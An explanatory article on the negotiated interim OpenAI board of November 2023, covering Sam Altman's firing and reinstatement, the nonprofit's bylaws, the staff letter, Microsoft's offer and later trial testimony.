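# The negotiated interim OpenAI board of November 2023

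## OpenAI's board and the firing that led to the talks

On 21 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the developer of the chatbot ChatGPT, agreed to take Sam Altman back as chief executive, four days after announcing his dismissal. The same deal replaced most of the board, leaving three members: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chair; Larry Summers, an economist and former US Treasury secretary; and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora and the only one who had sat on the board that fired Altman. This interim board, which OpenAI called its "initial board", had the task of finding more directors and overseeing an inquiry into the firing. A larger board followed in March 2024.

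Reporters worked out the outline of events at the time, mostly from anonymous sources. Much more came out in 2025 and 2026 through *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an early backer and former director, accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission. Former directors and executives testified under oath in pretrial depositions, and the jury in Oakland saw text messages from the days of the negotiation.

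A charity controlled OpenAI, so nobody outside the board could have settled the matter by voting the directors out, as large shareholders could have at an ordinary company.

### A charity in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit corporation, OpenAI, Inc. Its directors later decided that donations would not pay for the research they planned, and in 2019 they restructured so that OpenAI could take investors' money. Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024), in *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*, explain how the nonprofit kept control of the for-profit side. The nonprofit was the sole owner of OpenAI GP LLC, which was the general partner, the one with the power to decide, in the partnership that took money from outside investors and employees. OpenAI GP LLC also managed another subsidiary, in which Microsoft held 49%. Whoever controlled the nonprofit's board therefore controlled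 the for-profit side too.

The investors and employees had accepted a cap on their returns and a partnership agreement that put the nonprofit's board in charge. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governed another company in the group, opens with a notice that the duty to OpenAI's mission comes before any obligation to make a profit, and that there may never be a profit. The mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can) benefits all of humanity.

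Microsoft had committed $13 billion on these terms, but WABE's *How OpenAI's origins explain the Sam Altman drama* reported that the company had no seat on the board. The nonprofit also had no shareholders who could step in. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury in 2026 that nonprofit corporations have no owners and that one of the board's main duties is to choose and evaluate the chief executive (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer, but this part of his testimony is settled law.

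The investors had no vote, but they supplied the capital, as Fortune (2023) pointed out during the crisis, and that gave them practical influence.

### The six directors

At the start of November 2023 six people sat on the nonprofit board, an unusually small number for a company with a reported value of $80 billion, according to the BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos*. Three of them worked for OpenAI:

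- Sam Altman, co-founder and chief executive
- Greg Brockman, co-founder, president and chair of the board
- Ilya Sutskever, co-founder and chief scientist

The other three were independent directors, meaning that the company did not employ them:

- Adam D'Angelo of Quora, who had made his fortune at Facebook and other technology companies
- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, on the board since November 2018
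- Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, on the board since 2021

OpenAI stated that its independent directors held no equity. Fortune (2023) reported that no director could hold a financial interest in the company, but this looks like a mistake because Sutskever testified that he owned a stake when he left in 2024.

Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd all left the board during 2023, and the remaining directors did not replace them, so employees and outsiders now had three seats each. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and the departures created one.

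In a comment that Willison (2023) reposted, the pseudonymous writer Gwern suggested that the board's empty seats went unfilled because each side had reason to block the other's candidates. Altman had fallen out with Toner over a paper she co-wrote in October 2023. If she had left, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have been three of the five remaining directors, and could have filled every vacancy with people who agreed with Altman. Gwern was reconstructing this from outside, but it fits Sutskever's testimony that he discussed Toner's departure with Altman and, at least at one point, supported it.

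### The firing

Sutskever testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. In the autumn of 2023 he took his complaints to the three independent directors, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner. After one or all of them asked him for supporting screenshots, he wrote a 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against each other. Sutskever sent the memo only to the three directors, as a disappearing email. He was afraid that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would find a way to make them go away. Sutskever wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

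Most of the screenshots and several of the stories came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Under questioning, Sutskever admitted that he had not checked the stories with the other people involved, saying it "didn't occur" to him. He said the process that followed was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

On 16 November, Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and D'Angelo signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026). These four are the "old board" in the negotiation. The next day OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered the directors' work. It gave no example. It also said that Brockman would be "stepping down" as chair but staying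 on as an employee. The other directors had actually removed him from the board without warning him of the decision on Altman, and he resigned from the company the same day.

During the talks, staff and investors knew little more about the board's reasons than that one phrase, and fuller accounts came only later. In May 2024 Toner accused Altman of repeated dishonesty in what Fortune (2024) described as her first extensive remarks on the affair. At the trial McCauley spoke of "buckets of concerns" about resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior staff. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reported Toner's testimony that the directors had found out about the launch from social media. In recorded testimony quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026),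 Murati complained that Altman said one thing to one person and the opposite to another.

Toner said on 29 November 2023 that the decision had been about the board's ability to supervise the company, and denied a theory popular at the time that the directors had wanted to slow the development of AI. The sworn evidence mostly supports her account. Some of the alleged falsehoods concerned safety reviews, but Murati called her own concerns "completely management related", and the common thread is that the directors no longer believed what their chief executive told them.

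### Who could replace the board

The bylaws of OpenAI's nonprofit, which took effect in January 2016, set the rules for changing the board. The nonprofit filed them with the California attorney general as an attachment to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017). Only the corporation's "members" can elect or remove directors, set the number of seats or amend the bylaws, and they can remove a director without giving a reason. The members are the directors in office at the time.

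Only the old board could appoint a new one, so its directors had to consent to their own replacement.

The 2016 text may no longer have applied word for word. It caps the board at seven, but nine people held seats at the start of 2023, so the directors either had amended that clause or were ignoring it. The voting rule probably had not changed. According to Schizer's analysis for the trial, as summarised in Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), a simple majority of the nonprofit board could dismiss the chief executive until October 2025. The way the four directors removed Brockman also fits the old text.

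The bylaws give members two ways to act. They can hold a meeting after 48 hours' notice by telephone or email, where more than half of the members must attend and a majority of those present decides. They can also act without a meeting or notice if a majority of all members signs a written consent.

Decisions that belong to the board itself, such as hiring or firing an officer, follow a stricter rule. Without a meeting, every director must sign. This suggests how four directors could dismiss Altman as chief executive without calling a meeting that he and Brockman, as directors, would have attended. Four of six signatures were enough to remove both men from the board, and the remaining four could then dismiss Altman by unanimous signature. This is an inference from the bylaws, and published accounts differ from it on parts of the sequence. Fortune, for example, reported that Brockman lost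 his seat shortly after Altman's dismissal.

The same arithmetic applied to undoing the decision. With four directors in office, a majority is three. Here is how the count would run as directors came round to a new board, taking Sutskever first because he did in fact change sides on 20 November, and D'Angelo second purely for the sake of the example:

| Old directors in favour of a new board | Votes out of four | Result |
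|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | The old board stays |
| Sutskever | 1 | The other three can still act without him |
| Sutskever and D'Angelo | 2 | A tie, so nobody can add or remove a director |
| Sutskever, D'Angelo and either Toner or McCauley | 3 | The new board can take over |

Sutskever's switch therefore mattered less, legally, than it may have seemed. Altman's supporters had needed to win over three directors and now needed two more. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo still had the three signatures required to seat directors of their own choosing or to remove Sutskever. But if one more of them changed sides, the remaining two could no longer alter the board. The three had also lost the quick way of making board decisions, since unanimous written consent now required Sutskever's signature, though they could still outvote him at a meeting.

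In theory, two directors could pass a motion at a formal meeting if only three of the four attended. But a fourth director who opposed the motion could block it by attending, and any two directors could prevent a meeting by staying away.

Most of the staff demanded the board's resignation in a letter on 20 November, but resignation alone would not have been enough. If all four directors had resigned with no successors in place, there would have been no members left to elect any, so the successors had to be elected first or at the same moment. The bylaws allow this, because a director may submit a resignation that takes effect only upon a later event, such as the election of a replacement.

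Toner and McCauley had a veto as long as they stayed united. Everyone else could try to persuade them or make it harder for them to refuse, and Altman's side did plenty of both. But only they and their colleagues could take the final step. At the trial, Altman acknowledged that, legally, the outgoing board fired him, rehired him and appointed the new board, California Insider reported.

### Timeline, 16 to 29 November 2023

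The entries for the first five days draw mainly on Field, on the depositions and on Fortune (2023).

- **16 November:** Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and D'Angelo sign the document dismissing Altman.
- **17 November:** OpenAI announces the dismissal, with Murati as interim chief executive; Brockman loses his board seat and resigns from the company.
- **18 November:** Investors press for Altman's return; by Sutskever's recollection, this is also when the directors discuss a merger with Anthropic, a rival AI company.
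- **19 November:** Altman and Brockman come to OpenAI's offices to negotiate; the board instead appoints Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive.
- **20 November:** Microsoft offers Altman and Brockman a new research team, most of OpenAI's staff threaten to follow them, and Sutskever says he regrets his part in the firing.
- **21 November:** OpenAI announces an agreement in principle (a deal on the main points, with details to follow) for Altman's return and a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo.
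- **22 November:** Most of the world learns of the deal, which OpenAI had announced late in the evening in California; some accounts date Altman's return to this day.
- **23 to 28 November:** The parties work on the remaining details.
- **29 November:** OpenAI confirms Altman as chief executive and presents the interim board, with a nonvoting observer's place for Microsoft.

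## How the talks first failed and what reopened them

The directors did not have to negotiate, because Altman's supporters lacked the votes to bring him back as long as any two of the four directors refused. Over the weekend after the firing, the directors discussed Altman's return with him while also looking for someone else to run the company. They chose a replacement on Sunday 19 November, but two days later they agreed to take Altman back.

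### Altman's terms and the board's

Altman was in Las Vegas for a Formula 1 race when the directors dismissed him by video call. He flew back to San Francisco that day and set up what he has called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his house. The investor Ron Conway, the crisis-communications specialist Chris Lehane and the Airbnb chief executive Brian Chesky joined by video and phone. Lawyers worked in a room next to Altman's bedroom.

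Altman has said that his first reaction to the idea of returning was to refuse, because he would have to clean up the directors' mess while under suspicion himself. The AI commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, doubts that Altman ever meant to accept the firing, noting that he spent more than twelve hours a day on calls. His actions seem to fit that reading, though he could have been unsure whether he wanted the job back and still worked hard to have the choice.

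Altman had two main conditions. The directors who had fired him had to resign, and, according to Bloomberg News, the board had to clear him of wrongdoing.

The directors wanted something close to the opposite of the second condition. In a call after the firing, they pressed Altman to admit to a pattern of deception. People on the call told The New Yorker, in a passage that thezvi quotes, that he answered, "I can't change my personality." Altman says he does not recall the exchange. The two sides could have split the board seats, but there was no obvious compromise between a statement that Altman had done nothing wrong and an admission that he had. An outside inquiry, which Shear promised when he took the job, at least let them postpone the question.

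Investors wanted Altman back too. According to press reports, they included Microsoft, Sequoia Capital, Tiger Global and Thrive Capital, a venture firm about to lead a purchase of OpenAI shares. The directors had told the investors almost nothing. Microsoft learned of the firing moments before it happened, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, later said he "couldn't get anything out of anybody". Reid Hoffman, a Microsoft director who had left OpenAI's board earlier that year, called around to find out whether Altman had committed embezzlement or sexual harassment, and found no sign of either.

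On Saturday 18 November, The Verge reported that the directors had agreed in principle to resign and let Altman return, but had missed the deadline for doing so. The directors did not confirm this publicly at the time, but messages shown at the trial make it more believable. On Sunday, Altman complained to Murati that the board had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". On Monday, Murati told Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that the board was close to resigning. Field reports that he replied, "For real this time?"

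### The executives and Toner's remark

The executives the board had left in charge sided with Altman within a day or so. Bloomberg News reported that by Sunday Murati, Brad Lightcap (the chief operating officer) and Jason Kwon (the chief strategy officer) were all pressing for a new board.

Murati's position was the most awkward. She had supplied much of the material against Altman, and the directors had been counting on her support. *OpenAI #12*, thezvi's commentary on Keach Hagey's reporting for the Wall Street Journal, argues that the directors stayed quiet about their reasons largely to protect her as their source. If so, their silence backfired, because the staff got no explanation and Murati, who was best placed to give one, was calling for Altman's return.

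Toner was scathing about this in her testimony. Field quotes her as saying that Murati was waiting to find out which way the wind was blowing when Murati herself "was the wind". Toner said Murati would not serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, and had failed to see that her own support would have legitimized it.

Financial Express' *‘My concern with Sam was…’* reported that Murati, by contrast, testified that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" during those days and that the way the directors handled the firing "caused complete and utter chaos". She stood by her criticisms of Altman but still wanted him back. These positions are compatible, since keeping a bad manager may be better than losing the company, but they were of little use to a board that needed her to repeat her private criticisms publicly.

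At a meeting with the directors, the executive team argued that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled under oath that Toner answered, in effect, that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. He thought she had put it even more directly.

OpenAI's mission came before its business, and a company can become an obstacle to its own mission, so Toner's statement was less extraordinary for a director to make than it sounds to most people. Sutskever accepted the principle too. He said he could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which Toner would be right, but that in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no.

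Toner told the Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that the board had fired Altman to strengthen OpenAI and help it achieve its mission (Fortune, 2023). An OpenAI lawyer had warned the directors that they might be breaching their legal duties if the company fell apart. Toner called this an "intimidation tactic" by the company and took it as an attempt to make them resign. She replied that OpenAI was a "very unusual organization" whose mission came first.

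On this reading, the remark was an answer to a threat. If directors must always prevent the company's collapse, then anyone able to cause a collapse can dictate to them, and a board that exists to resist commercial pressure cannot accept such a duty. But the remark failed badly as persuasion, because directors who had not explained what Altman had done were telling the people in the room that their employer's destruction might be acceptable. The staff letter cited the remark as a grievance.

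### Looking for somebody else

The directors were also exploring ways to do without Altman. The most drastic was a merger with Anthropic, which Dario and Daniela Amodei had founded with other former OpenAI colleagues.

Most of what is known about the talks comes from Sutskever's deposition. On Saturday, or possibly Sunday, Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Sutskever did not know who had approached whom. The directors then held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including both Amodeis, who expressed excitement but also raised practical obstacles. The discussions ended "extremely briefly" after they began.

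Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea of a merger. He recalled that the others were much more supportive and that Toner seemed the keenest, but could not say whether anyone had argued for it. There is reason for some caution about how he ranked his colleagues' enthusiasm, because he was answering questions from OpenAI's lawyer about a plan he had disliked. Press accounts from the time reported only that Dario Amodei had turned the board down.

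OpenAI's charter makes the idea less surprising, since it describes circumstances in which OpenAI would stop competing with another developer and help it instead. Sutskever did not know what Anthropic's practical obstacles were, but Microsoft may have been one. According to the New Yorker article that thezvi discusses, Amodei had discovered while still at OpenAI that its deal with Microsoft allowed Microsoft to block mergers. If that provision was still in force in 2023, Microsoft could have stopped the plan on its own.

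The board also reportedly offered the chief executive's job to Nat Friedman, who used to run the software platform GitHub, and to Alex Wang of the data company Scale AI. Both declined, but Emmett Shear accepted.

### Sunday night

The best evidence of how the first round ended is 78 text messages that Altman and Murati exchanged over about fourteen hours, which were shown at the trial in 2026. Field describes them in detail.

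By Sunday Altman and Brockman were at OpenAI's offices, with Nadella mediating. Altman messaged Murati that D'Angelo was "trying to get the board to agree to a configuration", but did not describe the configuration. He and Nadella had told D'Angelo that this version did not work and that they needed to start preparing a "plan b". So at least one director was trying to arrange a compromise on Sunday, and Altman's side rejected it.

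Later Altman asked Murati whether things were going well or badly, because "satya and others" were anxious. She replied, "Directionally very bad. Sam this is very bad." Altman asked to join the board's meeting, and Murati told him the directors did not want him there. He said he was still willing to walk away if it would help, but worried they were preparing "crazy lawsuits" against him.

Murati then told Altman that the directors had given her all their reasons he could not be chief executive. She said they wanted a new one that night, and it would not be her. When Altman asked who, she answered, "New guy is rando twitch guy."

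Field puts this part of the exchange at around 2:30 on Monday morning, which is hard to reconcile with other reporting. *OpenAI names Twitch cofounder Emmett Shear new interim CEO* (Robison, 2023) was published at 11:55 on Sunday night, Eastern time. The exhibits most likely use Coordinated Universal Time, which would put this part of the exchange at about 6:30 on Sunday evening in San Francisco.

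Robison reported that Murati had been planning to rehire both Altman and Brockman. In the messages, Altman asked Murati whether D'Angelo knew that she had rehired him, and she said yes. This probably helps explain the hurry, since Murati was about to undo the board's decision and the directors had to either accept that or replace her as interim chief executive.

The board chose Shear and said in a statement the same day that it "firmly stands by its decision". The statement was the board's fullest explanation so far, but the reason was still essentially Altman's "lack of transparency" in his dealings with the board, which in its view had stopped it from supervising the company. Murati told Nadella that she was not putting her name on the statement.

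Murati's messages suggest that the first round failed because the directors had again convinced themselves that Altman could not be trusted with the job. D'Angelo's attempt at a compromise, however, suggests that a deal was still possible for part of the day. Both could be true, since the four directors disagreed. The search for another chief executive also gave them an alternative to reinstating Altman, and once Shear accepted the job, they no longer needed an agreement that night.

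### Microsoft's offer

Nadella responded to Shear's appointment by hiring Altman and Brockman to set up a new AI research team at Microsoft, with Altman as its chief executive. Microsoft would also take any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them.

Nadella testified that he made the offer to prevent what California Insider called "the wholesale implosion of OpenAI" and the loss of Microsoft's investment with it. His messages support his testimony. When he and Altman were drafting a public statement, Altman suggested saying that their top priority was "to save openai", and Nadella preferred a line about making sure that it "continues to thrive". GeekWire reported that Nadella, Scott and other Microsoft executives were also discussing with Altman who might sit on a new OpenAI board, which they would have had no reason to do if they had given up on OpenAI.

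Still, Microsoft's offer changed the talks more than anything else that happened on Monday. Before it, employees who wanted to leave in protest would have had to find new jobs, probably at different companies, and their teams would have broken up. Now they could move to Microsoft together and keep their boss. Microsoft had rights to use OpenAI's technology in its own products, so the new team would not have been starting from nothing.

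On Monday morning, Murati asked Nadella for a public statement of support for the OpenAI team because it was important not to "lose researchers to Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, who had recently started xAI. She later testified that rallying employees around Microsoft and Salesforce was a key part of her plan to hold the company together, according to Antena 3's *Dezvăluiri din interiorul OpenAI în procesul lui Elon Musk cu Sam Altman*.

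### The staff letter

Dozens of employees announced their resignations after Shear's appointment. The much larger threat came in an open letter on Monday 20 November. Its signatories said that they might leave for Altman's new team at Microsoft, and would do so imminently unless three things happened:

- all the current directors resigned
- the board appointed two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd"
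- the board reinstated Altman and Brockman

They complained that the way the directors removed the two men had "jeopardized all of this work" and that replacing Murati two days later went against the company's interests.

The second demand was more careful than the slogans of that weekend because it called for the old board to appoint successors, as the bylaws required, as well as leave. Of the two suggested successors, Taylor became chair of the interim board and Hurd did not join it.

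Most of the staff had signed by late morning on the East Coast, according to *OpenAI implosion provides high drama* (Meyer, 2023). Accounts of the total differ because the number kept rising. One widely used figure is 745 out of 770 employees, while Field gives more than 750, both about 97% of the staff.

Murati's name came first on the letter. Altman knew about it before it went to the board, since he had messaged her to ask whether it was time to send it. She thought it "wouldn't matter" and told him that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and only wanted to keep his "hand" off artificial general intelligence. He was discussing the letter's timing as a negotiating move with its first signatory, though this does not prove that he organised it.

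### Why people signed

It is tempting to treat 97% as a measure of Altman's popularity. It was probably not a very good one.

Money was one reason to sign. Thrive Capital had been about to lead a share purchase that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and many employees expected to sell some of their shares, in some cases for millions of dollars. Within hours of the firing Thrive put the deal on hold and suggested that it would go ahead only if Altman returned. Leaving for Microsoft would not have rescued the sale. An employee who cared mainly about the money therefore had a strong reason to threaten to leave, and to hope that the threat worked. (It did. Thrive went ahead after Altman's reinstatement.)

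Colleagues also pressured some people who hesitated, with pleading calls and messages. McCauley testified at the trial that the directors had heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to tell them, "There's been an evil coup," The Mendocino Voice reported. As the list grew, it became harder to be one of the few people not on it.

Others signed because they feared for the company, whatever they thought of Altman. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed without supporting him. She also told the jury that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. Sutskever and Murati also signed, although both had complained about Altman at length.

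Only a minority of signatories have explained why they signed, so nobody can say how many belonged to each group. But the letter could put pressure on the directors whatever the signatories' motives. The directors had to judge whether these people would leave, and someone who signed out of fear that the company would collapse might well leave once others did.

### Sutskever changes sides

Sutskever had badly misjudged how the staff would react to the firing. He testified that he had not expected them to cheer it or "to feel strongly either way".

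By the weekend, Ilya Sutskever's colleagues were telling him he had wrecked the company. Anna Brockman, whose wedding to Greg he had officiated, begged him at the office to reconsider. "You're a good person—you can fix this," she told him. On Monday morning he wrote publicly that he deeply regretted taking part in the board's actions, and he signed the employee letter, whose demands included his own resignation.

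In 2026 he said he had done it to try to keep the company from being destroyed, CBS News reported. Asked in his deposition about his financial stake, he said that on the Saturday he had not been concerned about losing it. He did not withdraw his criticisms of Altman.

Altman's supporters still legally needed two of the remaining three directors. But the defection weakened the board's case against Altman, which rested heavily on Sutskever's memo and Murati's screenshots. After Monday morning, both Sutskever and Murati were on record asking for Altman back. The directors could still have published the evidence, but they would have been citing two witnesses who had just signed a letter against them.

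### The go-betweens

Shear helped to reopen the talks as a mediator, although he would lose his own job if they succeeded. In his first public statements, he defended the directors on one point, writing that they "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety", and promised an inquiry into the firing. Meyer quotes him as adding that he was not crazy enough to take the job without the board's support for selling OpenAI's products.

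Bloomberg News reported on 21 November that Shear was telling people he would leave if the board could not give him its reasons for the firing in writing. Other accounts often describe this instead as a threat to resign unless he saw evidence of wrongdoing. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and the exact form of the threat remains uncertain. The report is also slightly at odds with Shear's public statement, which implies that the directors had already told him something about their reasons. Both could be true if the directors had explained their reasons orally and he then wanted a written account that he could check or show to the staff.

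If Shear did threaten to leave, the threat was serious. The directors had replaced both Altman and Murati within three days, and at least two other candidates had refused the job. If Shear had left too, they would have had to find a fourth chief executive while nearly the whole staff was in revolt. After the deal, Shear wrote that he was glad to have been part of the solution.

On the day of the firing, a representative of the company asked Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman and former OpenAI director, for help. The staff then suggested him for the new board. He knew both sides. The rest of his role is hard to establish, and the messages and testimony from the trial do not show him taking any of the main steps towards a deal.

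Chesky was one of Altman's advisers, though he is sometimes described as a mediator too. He spent hours on calls with Altman's team and passed criticism of the board to the technology journalist Kara Swisher. The Wall Street Journal reported that he was also a possible candidate for the new board. Nadella was closer to a mediator, since he dealt with D'Angelo and Murati as well as Altman. Murati called him a "voice of reason", but he was not neutral either, because he had just offered Altman a job.

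D'Angelo may have mattered more than any of them. He had a vote on the board, was still talking to Altman's side on Sunday, and had already proposed at least one compromise.

### What the directors could gain by holding out

If the directors refused to change their position, Altman could go to Microsoft and the staff could follow him, but OpenAI's models, contracts and name would stay with the company the board controlled.

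Carrying out any of the threats against them would also have been expensive:

| Who | What they threatened | What it would have cost them |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | To leave for Microsoft | The planned share sale, and probably much of the value of the shares they kept |
| Microsoft | To hire everyone | Much of the value of its investment in OpenAI |
| Thrive | To abandon the share purchase | A stake in the leading AI company of the time |
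| Altman | To work for Microsoft | Control of the company he had built |

Altman perhaps had the least to lose if OpenAI was ruined. He testified that he could have made a lot of money at Microsoft and had a "much easier life". But all of them preferred a restored OpenAI to a ruined one, which gave the directors leverage. They could make their departure conditional on an investigation, for instance, or on who would succeed them.

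thezvi argues that the board lost because Altman was willing to burn OpenAI down and the directors were not. He also thinks that the company could easily have carried on under someone else if Altman had not made that threat. The first claim fits how the story ended, though on Sunday the directors looked entirely willing. Toner had told the executives that destruction might serve the mission, and Murati believed that the board did not mind if everyone quit. Had this been a bluff, it was a convincing one.

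The second claim is harder to accept. It may have been true on Friday, if the directors had explained themselves and had Murati's support. By Monday, 97% of the staff opposed them, and they could no longer hand the company over quietly to a new chief executive.

Microsoft's offer also weakened the argument for letting the company fail. Toner's principle makes sense if OpenAI's collapse would stop a dangerous project, or at least take it away from someone the directors did not trust. But on Monday the likely result was that Altman would continue the work with much the same researchers at Microsoft, a shareholder-owned company where no nonprofit could dismiss him. The directors would have been left with a nonprofit that controlled very little. Even someone who shared all their doubts about Altman could conclude that this was worse for the mission than reinstating him under a board with some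 independence.

The exodus might never have happened on that scale. The signatories had written only that they "may" leave, moving hundreds of people takes time, and some might have changed their minds once the share sale was definitely dead. The directors could have tested this by waiting a week, but they could do so only once, and researchers who left for Google or xAI in the meantime would not have come back when the board gave in.

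The directors had little prospect of keeping Altman out of OpenAI, but they could refuse to sign until they had a say in the terms of his return. They kept this leverage as long as the company stayed together. Toner later described their choice as "Control Z", undoing the firing, or the company falling apart, which leaves out their power to bargain over the terms.

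## Deciding which directors would leave and who would stay

The talks were still going on the evening of Monday 20 November. Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, told staff that Altman, the remaining directors and Shear would continue them on Tuesday morning, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the technology reporter Lawler.

The two sides disagreed about who would stay on the board and about Altman's future role, according to one unnamed person familiar with the talks cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). On Sunday, Chang, Ludlow and colleagues (2023) had reported much the same in *Race to reinstate Sam Altman as OpenAI CEO reaches impasse*, also from unnamed sources. They reported that the directors had agreed in principle to step down and were already vetting possible successors. So even before the first round of talks collapsed, the directors seem to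 have accepted that they might have to leave, provided they had a say in who replaced them.

### The options

The parties had to decide whether all four members of the old board would leave or some would stay, and whether Altman and Brockman would get back the seats they had lost. The table shows what each side stood to gain, reconstructed from its positions and interests.

| Arrangement | Gain for Altman's side | Gain for the old board |
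|---|---|---|
| All four directors leave | Nobody who had fired Altman could do it again, and the staff got what they had demanded | A quick end to the pressure |
| One or more directors stay | The votes of directors who would have refused harsher terms | Somebody on the new board who knew the case against Altman |
| Altman and Brockman regain their seats | Two votes on new directors and on any inquiry | Very little, except perhaps a faster deal |

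Altman first demanded that everyone who had fired him resign, and most of the staff later backed him. At the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo pressed Altman about his conditions for returning, which California Insider described as firing the original board and vetting a new one with Nadella's approval.

For the directors, the problem was that this would have left OpenAI to people who knew the case against Altman only secondhand. It would also have set an awkward precedent in which a nonprofit board dismissed its chief executive, he threatened to take the staff with him, and every director who had voted against him was gone within a week.

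Giving Altman and Brockman their seats back would have been worse still for the old board. If they had joined Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo on a board of five, they would have needed only one ally to form a majority and control the inquiry into their own removal. If D'Angelo had also left, they would have held two of the four votes, enough to block any decision they opposed.

### Toner and McCauley

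Altman's side could not complete a deal without at least one of these two. 9to5Mac listed three compromises Altman made in return: he and Brockman stayed off the new board, an independent investigation would go ahead, and OpenAI's corporate structure would remain as it was. The last was probably not much of a concession, since nobody could have rebuilt the structure in a few days. It is harder to establish what the pair asked for.

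According to press accounts, the directors made the investigation a condition of their departure. Keeping D'Angelo on the board seems to have been another of their conditions, because Altman had wanted everyone who fired him to leave. But the evidence about who asked for what comes from unnamed sources and the terms of the deal. Toner and McCauley's published testimony is mostly about why they fired Altman and covers much less about how they bargained.

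In May 2024, on the podcast The TED AI Show, Toner gave her fullest public account of why the board gave way. She said people inside the company heard from early on that either Altman would return immediately, with no accountability and a "totally new board of his choosing", or the company would be destroyed. She added that these were never the only two options and that the outcome was neither of them.

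The terms partly support her. D'Angelo stayed, so the board was not totally new, and the investigation offered at least a prospect of accountability. It is less clear whether Altman chose the other two directors.

Toner also said on the podcast that the directors did not want the company to fall apart. This is slightly at odds with her remark to the executives about the mission, though a director can think that a company's destruction might serve its mission and still prefer to avoid it.

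She attributed some of the pressure to fear. She said that employees had seen Altman retaliate against critics, and that those with terrible experiences of him found it very hard to object once colleagues began calling for his return. If she is right, the directors looked more isolated than they were. She did not name any of these employees, so it is difficult to know how many there were.

The directors also came under pressure to leave before they had a deal. Toner said a lawyer told her that she would be breaching her duties unless she resigned immediately (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). She called the warning an intimidation tactic.

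If Toner had resigned at once, three directors would have remained, and two votes would have been enough to install a new board. With Sutskever on Altman's side, Altman's supporters would have needed only D'Angelo or McCauley. By staying until the successors were ready, Toner kept the veto that she and McCauley held together.

Toner's seat had already been in dispute before the firing. She said on the podcast that after her paper came out in October 2023, Altman lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. McCauley backed up part of this under oath. In deposition extracts published in Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, McCauley agreed that one incident behind the firing was Altman misrepresenting her as having said that Toner should obviously leave. On this evidence, Altman had wanted Toner off the board for weeks by the time she left in November.

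Neither Toner nor McCauley has softened her view of Altman since. When Toner resigned, she wished the OpenAI team and the incoming board all the best in a public post that, as Robison noticed, did not name Altman. In May 2024 she and McCauley published an article in The Economist. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes their conclusion that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". The Decoder reported that Taylor and Summers disputed the pair's allegations in a published reply.

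McCauley has said less in public, and most of what is known of her views comes from her deposition. In the parts the jury saw in 2026, according to Piedmont Exedra, she said the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" and were hearing about a toxic culture in which others copied Altman's dishonesty. She had joined believing that OpenAI's structure would help it resist pressure from investors.

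She also testified that she had doubts about whether Taylor, who would chair the board after she left, could make disinterested decisions about Altman. She agreed to leave despite these doubts, so the settlement probably did not satisfy her. Her doubts also help explain why the departing directors would have wanted D'Angelo to stay.

Toner gave some reasons for her own reticence in a 2025 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*. She said former directors remain bound by confidentiality in a way that former employees are not, and that she might have to testify, in which case lawyers could seize on small discrepancies between her statements. She denied holding back a bigger secret and said most of what remained was closer to boring detail. That would include the terms each director proposed and rejected, which are missing from the public accounts.

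Shivon Zilis, the former director who has children with Musk, testified that she had worried about directors being "expelled" for voting to remove Altman (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). "Expelled" describes the pressure on Toner and McCauley more accurately than the procedure, because together they could have refused.

### Sutskever

Sutskever had been calling for Altman's return since Monday morning because he feared that OpenAI would otherwise be destroyed, but he still lost his seat.

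Altman's supporters saw Sutskever's switch as a step towards removing the board, but they do not seem to have treated it as a reason to keep him on it. When Kevin Scott asked Murati whether the directors were really about to resign this time, she replied, "It seems so. Ilya signed our petition" (quoted by Field).

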